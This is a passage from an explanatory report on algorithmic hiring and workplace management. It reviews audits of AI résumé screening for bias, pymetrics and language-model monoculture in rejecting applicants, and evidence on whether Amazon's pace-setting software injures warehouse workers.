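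Like race and sex, the order of résumés is irrelevant but can affect a model's choice. When Roy and colleagues showed models two résumés at once, DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the stronger one 45% more often if it came second, and Nemotron-3-Ultra did so 58% more often. Both chose it less than half the time when it came first. An applicant to a firm using either model could be hurt more by the order of the files than by any average name effect that Gao and colleagues found.

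### Why the audits disagree

| Audit (2026) | What differed between versions | What the software produced | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Yes or no to a phone interview | Newer models: Black and female names, or nobody |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, pronouns, affiliations, adjectives | Salary estimate | Men |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Name | Written assessment of fit | Nobody consistently |
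| Roy and colleagues | Name | Score from 0 to 100 | Nobody consistently |
| Castleman and colleagues | Name, or awards and memberships | Forced choice between equals | Often women and Black candidates |

The age of the model explains some of the disagreement, since only the oldest model in the test by Gao and colleagues significantly preferred white names. It can't explain all of it, because the same model behaves differently in different tasks. GPT-4o-mini slightly favoured Black names in yes-or-no decisions, estimated higher pay for men, and wrote summaries whose tone barely depended on the name. Developers may have trained models against the most obvious bias, changing a hiring decision because of a name, without removing subtler associations between men and higher pay, but none of these audits tested that explanation.

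Averaging the results into one verdict on "AI" would therefore be a mistake. A firm needs to know how its own model behaves with its own prompt, on the output it uses. None of the five audits had human recruiters judge the same applicants, so they provide little direct evidence on whether software discriminates more than the people it replaces.

### People and software judging the same interviews

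The experiment at Monash University does make that comparison. From April 2024, Avery and colleagues advertised three real US jobs, for a programmer, a web designer and a content creator, and received 3,296 applications. They invited most of the applicants to record answers to five set questions on video or audio, with no interviewer present. A commercial AI tool and professional recruiters then scored the interviews from 0 to 5 using the same criteria. The tool used only transcripts, not the applicants' CVs, faces or voices. Its maker had trained it on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews.

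The analysis covers 1,019 interviews. "Minorities" in the table means under-represented racial minorities, who were mostly Black and Hispanic applicants.

| Share who were | All interviewed | Recruiters' top 25% | AI's top 25% | AI's top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 41.2% | 37.1% | 51.9% | 57.8% |
| Minorities | 32.4% | 30.3% | 37.4% | 42.0% |

The share of women was about 15 percentage points higher in the AI's top quarter of applicants than in the recruiters' top quarter, and the share of minorities was about 7 points higher. The recruiters gave so many applicants identical marks that their top 10% was the same group as their top 25%.

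A shortlist with more women is not necessarily less discriminatory. If 1,000 interviewees in the same proportions, 412 women and 588 men, competed for 250 places on a shortlist, the recruiters would pick about 93 women and 157 men, an impact ratio of 0.84 for women. The AI would pick about 130 women and 120 men, an impact ratio of 0.65 for men. Only the AI's shortlist would call for scrutiny under the four-fifths rule. Whether that shortlist was biased depends on whether the women gave better interviews.

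About a year after the applications, Avery and colleagues found roughly 80% of the applicants on LinkedIn and checked whether each had a new job or role, whether those who had been unemployed had found work, and whether each applicant held a senior title. The table gives the percentage-point difference in each outcome for applicants who scored one standard deviation higher, roughly the step from an average applicant to one in the top sixth.

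| Outcome a year later | AI score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 | +3.9 |
| Unemployed applicant found work | +7.9 | +1.2 (not significant) |
| Senior job title | +6.1 | −1.2 (not significant) |

Avery and colleagues conclude that the AI's scores generally predicted success at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores. The AI's advantage was slightly smaller than that for the first outcome and larger for the other two. When they included both scores in one calculation for the first outcome, the AI's effect barely changed and the recruiters' fell to 0.9 points, so the recruiters' scores added almost no useful information to the AI's.

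The recruiters' marks also had familiar weaknesses. Marks for later answers stayed very close to the mark for the first, which suggests that the recruiters made up their minds early. Their marks drifted over the day, and nearly half fell between 3 and 4.

This is the best evidence that software can beat recruiters on both accuracy and diversity, but there are several reasons to be careful with it:

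- Even the AI's score explained only about 2% of the variation in who got a new job.
- Getting a job is not the same as doing it well, and nobody measured these applicants' work.
- The interview platform had more than 60% of the Fortune 100 as customers. Some applicants may have found jobs because other employers used the same tool and it liked them again.
- The recruiters watched or listened to the interviews while the AI read transcripts. Recruiters who read the same transcripts might also have been kinder to women and minorities, in which case hiding faces and voices did the work.
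- There were only four recruiters, and others might have done better.

The outcomes don't fully settle the question about men either. A higher AI score raised the chance of success by about as much for men as for women, but to rule out bias, one would also need to show that men and women with the same score did equally well.

### Who leaves before the scoring

A firm that adopts this kind of interview adopts its format as well as its scoring, and the format drove people away. Avery and colleagues found that 40% of people invited to a recorded interview completed it, compared with 85% of a control group who were asked only to click a link to confirm their interest. Clicking a link takes much less effort than an interview, so the fairer comparison is with a live video interview, which 68% completed. The live interview group had only 94 people, but the 28-point difference is too large to be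 due to chance.

Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview, while men and women in the control group were equally likely to continue. The evidence that the format caused this gap is borderline (p = 0.055). The gap left a pool about five points more male, but the AI favored women enough to more than offset this in this experiment, and its top quarter was still over half female.

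The best-qualified applicants left at about the same rate as everyone else. Among those with CV scores in the top 10%, 92% continued in the control group and 44% completed a recorded interview, a drop of 47 points. On other measures of quality, the drop ranged from 38 to 53 points. Firms therefore can't assume they would have rejected the applicants who give up.

Applicants seemed to mind the recording more than the AI. Telling them that AI rather than a person would assess the interview reduced completion by three points, which could be chance. In a separate survey experiment with 606 people in similar occupations, those who imagined a recorded interview rated the process as less fair than those who imagined a live one (6.6 versus 7.8 out of 10). They also thought the firm had invited more of their competitors.

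An earlier paper, *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024), found that telling applicants for a web developer job that AI would assess them narrowed the gap between men's and women's completion rates by 36%. In the later experiment, AI assessment had a small effect and did not raise women's completion rate.

### Age and disability

Researchers know much less about how software treats older and disabled applicants, but human recruiters' record gives reason to worry. Kline and colleagues found that employers contacted applicants whose graduation dates implied an age over 40 less often, by 0.6 percentage points, a smaller penalty than the one for Black names. But a 2023 review by Lippens and colleagues, cited by Keita and colleagues, covered nearly all the matched-application experiments published between 2005 and 2020 and found discrimination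 against older and disabled candidates at least as severe as discrimination by ethnicity.

Most of the 2026 audits do not test for age or disability bias. Gao and colleagues gave both applicants in each pair the same age, and Castleman and colleagues varied only race and sex. Keita and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Glazko and colleagues, which found that GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it listed disability-related awards, and that instructions about fairness reduced the penalty. However, few résumés list such awards, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

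*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tested the kind of ranking software that matching systems use. The researchers, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, invented 100 applicants for five jobs, added signals of sex, age, disability, language or place of residence, and had the software rank them. No signal moved the scores or shortlists beyond the limits the researchers had set. Two ranking measures gave borderline results, one of them for résumés with no signal added, which suggests noise more than bias. The result is mildly reassuring, but the sample is small, the applicants are artificial, and ManpowerGroup has an interest in the outcome.

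Matched résumés may also be a poor way to test for bias by age or disability. Career length and degree dates reveal age, so an invented older applicant with the same experience as a 25-year-old would look unrealistic. Disability can affect how someone performs in the assessment. A person with a speech impairment might give a good interview that the transcription software garbles, and a person with slow reactions might do badly in a timed game that has little to do with the job. The Monash experiment compared applicants by sex and race, so it cannot show whether a transcript-based tool treats such people fairly. Mobley v. Workday, the US class action over screening software, includes age discrimination claims and may produce the applicant data that researchers lack.

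## What happens when one vendor screens applicants for many employers?

An applicant whom one firm's software misjudges can apply to another firm, but that helps less if the other firm uses the same software. When many employers rely on the same or similar algorithms, often from one vendor, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. A weak form of it existed before AI, since firms that all require a degree reject the same people. One vendor can serve many large employers. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, wrote that over a third of the Fortune 100 used the interview platform HireVue, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, put the share at over 60% in May 2023.

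Bommasani and colleagues could measure the effect on real applicants because pymetrics gave them its records, which hiring vendors almost never do. The company could ask them to remove confidential information but had no other control over what they published. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at the 156 employers.

Pymetrics trained each model on a firm's current employees, so a bank whose analysts tend to play the games cautiously would get a model that gives cautious applicants a higher score. Another bank with similar analysts would probably get a similar model. Pymetrics also reused applicants' stored game results, so each applicant was scored on the same results every time. Positions often shared a model, since 555 models served the 1,746 positions. Someone who applied for two positions with the same model received the same score for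 both. This seldom happened across companies, though 42 of the models were used at more than one.

### How pooling hides adverse impact

According to Lichtenberg, the company had already pooled all its applicants across employers and positions and found no disparity large enough to attract legal scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues get the same result when they pool the data. The software recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold.

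However, nobody applies to pymetrics as a whole. Each employer fills one position at a time, and US guidelines judge adverse impact in the same way. Stanford HAI illustrates the problem with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it could look like this:

| Job | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Black rate divided by white rate |
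|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 680 of 1,000 | 560 of 1,000 | 1.21 |
| Finance | 370 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.62 |
| Both together | 1,050 of 2,000 | 1,160 of 2,000 | 0.91 |

The pooled ratio is acceptable, but a Black applicant for the finance job faces severe adverse impact, and the warehouse's more favorable selection rate doesn't help her.

The real data show a similar pattern. Bommasani and colleagues individually tested the roughly 770 positions where at least 30 applicants had given their race, and 82 of them (10.62%) had adverse impact against Black applicants. These 82 positions were popular, and 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants went to them. Stanford HAI reports this as 26% of Black *applicants*, but the share who applied to at least one of them is higher, at 30.7%.

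| Group | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications going to them | Extra recommendations at equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 | 25.87% | 11,513 |
| Asian | 47 | 14.74% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 6 | 1.56% | 647 |
| White | 4 | 0.82% | 1,519 |
| Women | 17 | 0.56% | 1,218 |

The last column shows how many more applications would have advanced if the software had recommended the group as often as the most selected group at those positions. For Black applicants, that is about 29 more per 100 applications, five times the pooled gap of 5.8 points. Adding them would raise the pooled rate for Black applicants to about 60%, slightly above the white rate. Black applicants must therefore have outscored white applicants for some other jobs, or applied more often to jobs where most applicants passed. Either pattern narrows the pooled gap, which counts in pymetrics's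 favor.

Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms, but the researchers used a correction that should keep these to about 5% of the positions flagged, or roughly four of the 82. Missing data is a bigger problem, because about 62% of applicants did not identify themselves as belonging to one of the four racial groups. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the positions and people affected, and they are very likely right. But the percentages could be too high or too low if the people who left the question blank differed from those who answered.

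Nobody knows why the gaps arose. The games do not ask for a name, sex or race. In *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith 2026), an interview with the researchers, Sarah Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone who has never missed a meal may take risks differently from someone close to poverty. She also suspects that the current employees whose results trained the models were not very diverse, but the study's data do not include them. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

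Bana says the paper contains no causal evidence. Stanford HAI goes too far when it concludes that the tools "increase racial bias", because the study has no record of how the same employers chose applicants before they bought the software, and recruiters might have done worse. The study does show that a vendor can pass its own audit while its software has severe adverse impact in dozens of positions. The same could happen under New York City's audit law, because the city's guidance appears to call for pooling data across employers.

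### Failing every time

The study's other main finding is that systemic rejection, in which every employer a person applies to rejects them, is more common than it would be if each decision were independent. The average position rejected 41.8% of its applicants, so with independent decisions, about 3% (0.418⁴) of people who applied four times would be rejected every time. In the data, 10% were. Among people who applied ten times, 4% were rejected every time, compared with the one or two people in 10,000 expected if decisions were independent.

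The 3% figure is probably too low a benchmark, because it treats all positions as equally selective. Suppose half of the people apply to four easy positions that each reject 20% of applicants, and the other half apply to four hard ones that each reject 64%. The average rejection rate is still 42%, but now about 8.5% of people are rejected every time (0.2% of the first half and 17% of the second), even though no decision influences any other. Bommasani and colleagues therefore multiplied the actual rejection rates of the positions each person applied to, then averaged the results across applicants. Observed systemic rejection exceeded this fairer baseline at every number of applications, by far more than chance could explain.

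Fairly few people were affected. About 84% of the applicants applied to only one pymetrics position. Among those who applied to four, the 10% who failed every time were about 3,600 people, and among those who applied to ten, the 4% who failed every time were about 20. The study counts positions rather than employers, and the average employer had 11 positions, so some of these people may have failed repeatedly at one firm. Most of them presumably also applied to firms that did not use pymetrics, whose results are not in the data. But for someone applying mainly to large firms, which share vendors the most, the true rate of failing everywhere could be high.

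### Whether other employers' decisions are independent

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether ordinary hiring produces the same pattern by reanalyzing the callback data that Kline and colleagues collected from Fortune 500 firms. They treated invented résumés with the same name and personal traits as one applicant, then compared how often every employer ignored an applicant with how often this would happen by chance.

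| Applications per invented applicant | Invented applicants | Expected to get no callback | Actually got no callback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The two columns match closely, with no statistically significant difference between them. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that excess systemic rejection may come from one central system assessing everyone.

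This comparison is weaker than it looks because the invented résumés had equivalent qualifications. Real applicants differ in ability, and competent recruiters at four firms will often agree that an applicant is weak. Recruiters had little reason to agree about the invented applicants, so their decisions would look independent even if recruiters are nearly unanimous about real people. A fair comparison would need many real people who had applied to the same firms, some using pymetrics and some not.

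The researchers also simulated what would happen if applicants applied more widely. They asked pymetrics to score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with every available model, and got results for 939 applicants and 495 models. Even the least successful applicant passed with 52 models (11%). This is somewhat reassuring, because it means the software did not rate anyone a bad worker in general. But that applicant has no way to find out which 52 models those are.

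Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the simulation then limited each person to a more realistic set of models, averaging 145. The set included the models for positions the person had applied to and any others that had assessed at least one of the same applicants. With positions drawn at random from this set, a person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. Each extra application therefore removes roughly a quarter of the remaining risk, instead of half. A 0.1% risk is a strict target, and only 19 of the 3.4 million real applicants applied to 20 or more pymetrics positions. Getting an interview, and not just a pass, would take even more applications.

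### When a repeated rejection is a wrong

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) retells the story of Kyle Behm from a 2016 book by O'Neil. Employers repeatedly rejected Behm, and he eventually learned that they were all using the same hiring algorithm, which had seemingly detected his mental health condition and marked him down for it. Most people would say that something had gone wrong, but they might disagree about whether the problem was the bad rule or its use by every employer.

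Creel and Hellman think the wrong lies in every employer using the same arbitrary rule. They first argue that a single employer with an arbitrary rule does not wrong the people it rejects. By "arbitrary" they mean that the rule serves the employer's own aims badly, as when a manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces. An applicant could object to this only if the employer had a duty to pursue its own interests efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to think it does. Rejecting someone because of race is wrong, but for a different reason. On this view, an insurer whose filter rejects a claims clerk over an eight-month gap in her work history does not wrong her just by using a crude filter.

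When many employers use the same rule, it can shut a person out of most jobs in a field. This does serious damage to the person's life, and Creel and Hellman point out that it matters on many moral theories, whether they emphasise freedom, capabilities or the position of the worst off. Harm on that scale needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none because it does not help the employer. A rule that predicts performance well has one, but Creel and Hellman think that helping firms meet their aims may not be a sufficient reason when the exclusion is very broad. Their objection would therefore apply even to software that passed every test of group fairness.

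One proposed remedy is to make screening less uniform by adding randomness. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and two equally accurate models each find nine of them, but one misses Alice and the other misses Juan. If every firm uses the first model, they all miss Alice. If each firm picks one of the two models at random, each has a 50% chance of missing her, and the chance that four firms all miss her is one in 16. The firms lose nothing, because the models are equally accurate.

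One defense of shared screening is that a correct low score should also repeat across employers. If four insurers need a clerk who can understand a policy document and an applicant cannot, all four should reject him, and a system in which one hired him by mistake would not be fairer. Hedden and Raghavan add that a shared algorithm doesn't change how many people end up without a job. In their example, three candidates compete for one job at each of two firms, and every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, a given candidate is left out in two of the six possible orders. If they rank separately, she is left out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, so her chance of having no job is one third either way.

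This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture itself makes people unemployed, and it means the 10% figure should not be read as extra unemployment. When pymetrics fails one applicant at four firms, someone else gets through. But the example assumes that all candidates are equally likely to come last, which doesn't fit Behm's case. If a shared algorithm has a consistent fault, it harms the same people each time. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this would last, since any decent algorithm would take new credentials and recent performance into account. They are probably right over several years, but pymetrics kept its game results for nearly a year, and that is a long time for someone who needs a job.

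They also doubt that fairness requires giving everyone a chance, because job candidates are not equally qualified and so do not have equal claims to a job. Creel and Hellman's example avoids this objection because Alice is as qualified as the others. The example is much less persuasive for applicants whom every good model would reject.

Hedden and Raghavan accept one criticism of monoculture, that it wastes information. Suppose any test wrongly fails a strong applicant 20% of the time. If four firms share one test, 20% of strong applicants fail at all four, compared with only 0.16% if the firms use independent tests of the same quality. With independent tests, more weak applicants will also pass at least one, but firms with a fixed number of jobs can raise their pass marks in response. In a model by Peng and Garg that Hedden and Raghavan describe, the probability that only the best candidates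 get hired approaches 100% as the number of firms with independent tests grows.

Sharing a screening algorithm can also hurt employers. In a 2021 model by Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan, each of two firms does better by choosing a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own, whatever the other firm does. Yet the two workers they hire can be worse on average than if both firms had kept their own methods. Vendors could avoid the problem by combining many different algorithms into one score, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical.

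The pymetrics study cannot settle which side is right about its applicants, because Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job. Some of the 3,600 people who failed four times may have been poor candidates for all four positions. If the scores are accurate, much of the excess systemic rejection comes from the software judging the same people consistently. To the extent that the scores reflect a bad evening or an unfamiliar kind of game, the software has repeated one mistake across four applications.

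### Language models may agree even more

Pymetrics scored applicants on games, but language models that read résumés could cause the same problem, because different vendors often build on the same few models or similar training data. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper by Bommasani, Creel and others, proposed that systems with shared components would tend to reject the same people, even if the systems were not identical.

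Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested this with ten openly available models from ten companies. They generated 760 pairs of realistic applicants for 76 graduate occupations and asked each model to choose one applicant from each pair to interview. They varied the name and graduation date of one applicant to signal race, sex and age. They tested each model twice, once when it had only learned to predict text and again after it had been trained to follow instructions.

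All ten raw models rejected the same applicant 5.6% of the time, and this rose to 17.3% after the further training. If the models had chosen by coin toss, all ten would have rejected the same applicant about 0.1% of the time, so both figures show strong agreement. Most of the increase seems to have come from the models getting better at matching skills and experience to the job, and here the reply about correct low scores is strongest. If all ten models always picked the stronger of two applicants, every model would rightly reject the same half of the applicants.

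Merit cannot explain the differences between groups, however, because the variations had identical qualifications. Among the eight combinations of race, sex and age, the share rejected by all ten trained models ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%. Age caused most of this gap. The further training made models 3.6% less likely to choose applicants over 45, relative to those under 35, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten. An older applicant would therefore often face the same bias at firms that use different models. In the Olmo family of models, Bone and colleagues traced the change to the training stage that also most improved the models' choices, so developers may find it hard to remove the bias without losing some of the improvement.

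The test was limited to ten models small enough to run on a single chip, and firms may use larger ones. Real recruiters also choose from hundreds of applicants instead of two. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated a whole hiring market in which firms used one model, several models from one company, or models picked at random. According to Bone and colleagues' summary, some applicants were rejected by every model even when firms used different ones. Applicants rejected by one firm may therefore have less of a second chance than expected at a firm that uses another vendor.

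## Do systems that set the pace and monitor workers damage their health?

Software that manages warehouse workers can time every item they handle in a ten-hour shift, and critics say this makes them work faster than their bodies can stand. Most of the evidence comes from Amazon, which tracks workers' pace with software, has to report injuries to the federal safety regulator, and has asked its own analysts whether speed causes injuries. There is good evidence that very fast, repetitive work injures people there, but it is much less certain how much of the injury the software causes.

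### From an hourly target to a strained back

The Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024) is the fullest account of how Amazon sets the pace of work. The committee's majority staff wrote it for their chairman, Bernie Sanders, and it argues against the company. Over 18 months, the staff interviewed 135 workers and collected more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from them. Amazon supplied 285 documents, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff, and no emails.

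In its published reply of December 2024, Amazon objected that 135 people are a tiny fraction of a US workforce of more than 800,000 and that nobody had verified their stories. People who volunteer to talk to investigators are not a random sample. Their accounts are good evidence of how the system works, but not of how many people it hurts.

The process starts with the number of items a worker is expected to handle per hour, which Amazon calls a "rate". Workers told the committee of rates of up to 350 items an hour for putting goods on shelves, up to 450 for picking them off, and 600 packages an hour on a heat-sealing machine. At 600 an hour, a worker handles one package every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks.

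The software then measures the work. At many stations a timer restarts with every scan, and one worker said he had to average 13 seconds or less between scans. The software also adds up the minutes when a worker scans nothing. In one case from Amazon's records, it logged 48 idle minutes for a man who said he had needed the toilet several times. His manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back and gave him a written warning for the other 34.

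Amazon told the committee that each week it compares workers with others doing the same job in the same building. The slowest 5% may face discipline, and repeated discipline leads to dismissal, although Amazon says it rarely fires anyone this way. It also says it has no fixed quotas and expects only what most of a team already achieves.

Ranking workers by speed sets no natural limit on the pace. Out of 100 pickers, five will always be the slowest. If those five speed up to avoid a warning, five others take their place, and the average everyone has to keep up with rises. In 2020 Amazon softened this by writing up only people who worked at half the expected rate or less. The committee could not establish whether that rule still applies.

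The injuries come from repetition. Muscles, tendons and spinal discs need time to recover from each load, and the risk grows with force, awkward posture, the number of repetitions and the hours spent on them. Amazon's ergonomics policy rates strain injuries as "very likely" when a worker repeats a movement often and for much of a shift. Workers also said they skipped safe technique, such as bending at the knees or asking for help with a heavy box, because it took too long. In Amazon's safety data for 2025, strains and sprains of this kind make up more than half of recordable injuries.

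The software affects workers' health indirectly, by setting the target and penalizing those who miss it. Workers who made the same movements as often under a human foreman with a stopwatch would presumably get the same sore shoulders.

### Project Soteria

The committee found out about Amazon's own research on the question only because an employee mentioned it while testifying in a Washington state case. Amazon then handed over eight internal documents, all of which the committee had specifically requested. They do not include the first report from the main study, Project Soteria, or any messages about why managers rejected the study's advice.

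Soteria began in 2020, when injury rates in Amazon's warehouses fell to 40% below their 2019 level in the first months of the pandemic. To find out why, the team analysed more than four million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and tested 42 possible factors, including the weight people lifted and the number of warnings they received.

Injuries were most strongly linked to the volume of orders, the number of items each person handled per hour and the total weight lifted. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for working too slowly, an increase the team attributed to stress and fear of dismissal. The team also estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off cut the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

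| What the Soteria team proposed | Their evidence | What Amazon did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pandemic pause on warnings for slowness (2020) | The pause had helped to lower injuries | Refused |
| Test more flexible time off at some sites (2020) | Fewer reported injuries among people with more time off | Refused |
| Warn the slowest 3% instead of 5% (August 2020) | Same as for the pause | Adopted it in October 2020, later went back to 5% |
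| Move pickers to another job for at least a quarter of the shift (2021) | 50% fewer strain injuries in a three-month pilot at one warehouse | Gave no evidence of adopting it, though it says it uses some job rotation |
| Leave 10 to 15 seconds between robot-carried shelves (2022) | Injuries rose with pace at robotic sites | Cancelled the pilot after a second team's review |

According to the August 2020 document, the first two refusals came about because senior managers wanted ideas that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" or on-time delivery. The team then looked for the fastest pace that would not add injuries. They calculated that pickers could go from 282 to 341 items an hour, but only if Amazon made several other changes, including full staffing and over 600% more unpaid time off. Another was a large increase in warnings, which is hard to reconcile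 with the team's finding that warnings were associated with more injuries.

The rotation pilot is the most encouraging result, since the pickers' average rate fell from 300 to 260 items an hour at first but ended above 300. However, the pilot covered only one building for three months in spring, and a single site has few enough strain injuries in that time that the halving could be partly luck.

### The second team's answer

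In 2022 Amazon's head of workplace safety asked Core AI, a group of economists, engineers and scientists, to check Soteria's work, and the group reached the opposite conclusion. Using data from May 2020 to March 2022, it found that people who worked faster got hurt less, and that those who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The group suggested that slower workers had more "frailty", meaning they were inherently more likely to be injured. Amazon says its economists showed Soteria to be flawed and that the company never used the project's findings.

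The two findings are compatible. Suppose a skilled picker handles 300 items an hour and has a 3% chance of injury in a year, while a less skilled one handles 200 and has a 6% chance. A higher target then makes both work 10% faster, and their risks rise to 4% and 8%. The faster picker is safer both before and after the change, but the higher target has raised the risk for both by a third.

Core AI compared workers with one another, but the complaint against Amazon depends on how a higher target affects the same worker. The team had no data on expected rates and acknowledged that people facing a high target might rush and get hurt more often. It also could not follow individuals over time, so some of its slow workers may have been slow because they were already in pain.

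Soteria's finding on warnings has the same weakness. A picker with a sore shoulder might slow down, get a warning for slowness, and report the injury a week later. The warning would then come first in the data and look like the cause. The result on time off has another problem. Soteria counted reported injuries, and someone with plenty of time off can rest a bad back at home and never report it.

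A Core AI economist, Austin Nichols, testified that Soteria had failed to control for other factors and disputed that the pause on warnings had caused the fall in injuries. After six weeks of testimony, the Washington judge threw out the citations, ruling that the state's safety agency had not established that Amazon's pace of work was hazardous. Amazon reports that the decision survived an appeal. The ruling is a reason not to treat Soteria as proof, but it doesn't show that the pace is safe, which Amazon did not have to prove.

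The Senate HELP Committee points out that Amazon rejected the 2020 proposals about two years before Core AI reviewed anything, and that the surviving documents show concern about productivity but no objection to the statistics. Criticism of Soteria's methods doesn't rebut this point.

### Project Elderwand

Project Elderwand, a second internal study from around 2021, estimated how many items a person can pick in a shift before the load on the lower back becomes excessive. It covered pickers at robotic warehouses, where machines bring the shelves to a standing worker. The study put the upper limit at 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour. The average picker made 2,398, and at some sites the number exceeded 3,000.

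They estimated that keeping to the limit would reduce the risk of strain injuries by 19.1%. This figure deserves some suspicion because going from 2,398 picks to 1,940 is also a 19.1% cut, so they seem to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks. They also reported that each extra 100 items per shift raises injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%. If that is a relative increase, removing 458 picks would lower the risk by only about 3% to 4%. The documents do not explain the difference, and the benefit of the cap depends heavily on which estimate is right.

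To enforce the limit, the team wanted to adapt software that already offered workers an optional 30-second stretch or breathing exercise every hour. The new version would stop assigning work to anyone working too fast. Amazon ran only a small trial, to see whether the breaks would disrupt operations. According to the planning document, the trial would be too small to measure any effect on strain injuries.

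Amazon now says the pilot "showed that the intervention was ineffective", but its witness in Washington said that, for technical reasons, the software had not been able to enforce the limit. The pilot therefore can't show whether holding workers to 1,940 picks protects their backs. Amazon did not try another way of enforcing the limit, such as lowering the expected rate. It kept the optional breaks, which, according to another passage in the same document, had not reduced recorded strain injuries.

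### Amazon's injury rates

Employers must report each site's injuries to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), so anyone can check Amazon's overall record. A recordable injury is one that needs more than first aid or keeps the worker from his normal job. The figures below come from *Failure to Deliver* (2025) by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions that wants Amazon's workers to organise, but the center used the numbers Amazon filed.

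| Year | All recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers | Worker missed days | Worker moved to lighter duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 2021 | 7.9 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 2022 | 6.9 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| 2024 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 4.5 |

Amazon reports that in 2025 its injury rate fell by 16% at US sites classed as warehouses and by 19% at those classed as couriers. Applying these declines to the 2024 figure gives about 5 injuries per 100 workers. This is the largest one-year improvement since 2020, but it still falls well short of the goal Amazon set in 2021 to halve its rate to about 3.3 by 2025.

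Amazon and the Strategic Organizing Center each measure progress on injuries from the year that suits them. Amazon starts in 2019, the worst year in the committee's data, when its warehouses had nine injuries per 100 workers. The warehouse rate had fallen 39% from that level by 2025. The Strategic Organizing Center starts in 2020, when the pandemic pause had made the rate unusually low. Measured from that year, the rate fell by roughly a quarter.

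The change in the type of injury matters as much as the total. Amazon emphasises the fall in injuries that kept a worker off for at least a day, which it puts at 75% between 2019 and 2023. The table shows the same trend from 2020, but injuries that put people on lighter duties rose over those years. Together the two kinds fell only from 5.9 to 5.7 per 100 workers by 2024. Amazon may have become better at finding easier work for injured people, which is good for them but doesn't prevent injuries.

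### Compared with which warehouses?

Amazon and its critics disagree most about whom to compare it with. The Strategic Organizing Center compared Amazon's warehouses with all other US warehouses in 2024 and found 6.2 recordable injuries per 100 workers at Amazon and 3.7 at the others. For injuries that led to time off or lighter duties, the rates were 5.9 and 3.0.

Amazon prefers to use the official average for warehouses with at least 1,000 employees, which was 5.4 in 2023, compared with 4.8 for warehouses of all sizes. It says that the buildings in this comparison have 1,400 employees on average. Size may well matter, so controlling for it is reasonable. But Amazon runs about two-thirds of the country's warehouses of that size and employs nearly 80% of the people in them, so the average mostly reflects Amazon's own warehouses.

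Amazon also points to its courier sites, which had 6.3 injuries per 100 workers in 2023, when that industry's average was 9.7. But in its 2021 filings it moved 393 sites from the warehouse category to the courier category, and the Strategic Organizing Center saw no change in the work at those sites. Comparing parcel sorters with an industry that includes van drivers makes the sorters look safe. An Amazon representative told The Nation (2024) that the categories are "subjective" and that competitors report under different codes. That is a fair point, but it makes Amazon's favourable comparison as doubtful as the unfavourable one.

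Nobody outside Amazon can be sure that its injury figures are complete. The Senate staff allege that on-site first-aid centres treat people who should see a doctor, which keeps some injuries out of the records. Amazon denies this and says that an OSHA investigation of its record-keeping found only small clerical errors. Under-recording would mean that Amazon's true injury rate is higher than the recorded one, and it could also distort trends if the centres' practices changed.

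### Beyond Amazon

European surveys cover many more kinds of work, though they rely on what workers say about their jobs. The European Commission's AIM-WORK survey, which ran in 2024 and 2025, represents the working-age population of all 27 EU countries. *Algorithmic management and working conditions in Europe* (Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani, 2026) uses it to compare particular practices. Workers under algorithmic management generally reported less autonomy, more difficulty taking breaks and more work-related stress.

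However, the results varied a great deal by practice. Software that directs how people do tasks or how fast they work had the strongest links to lost discretion and harder work. Workers exposed to several practices at once tended to have worse outcomes. An earlier report on the same survey (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) found that some forms of digital monitoring and management had no significant link to working conditions, while the full combination was linked to generally worse ones.

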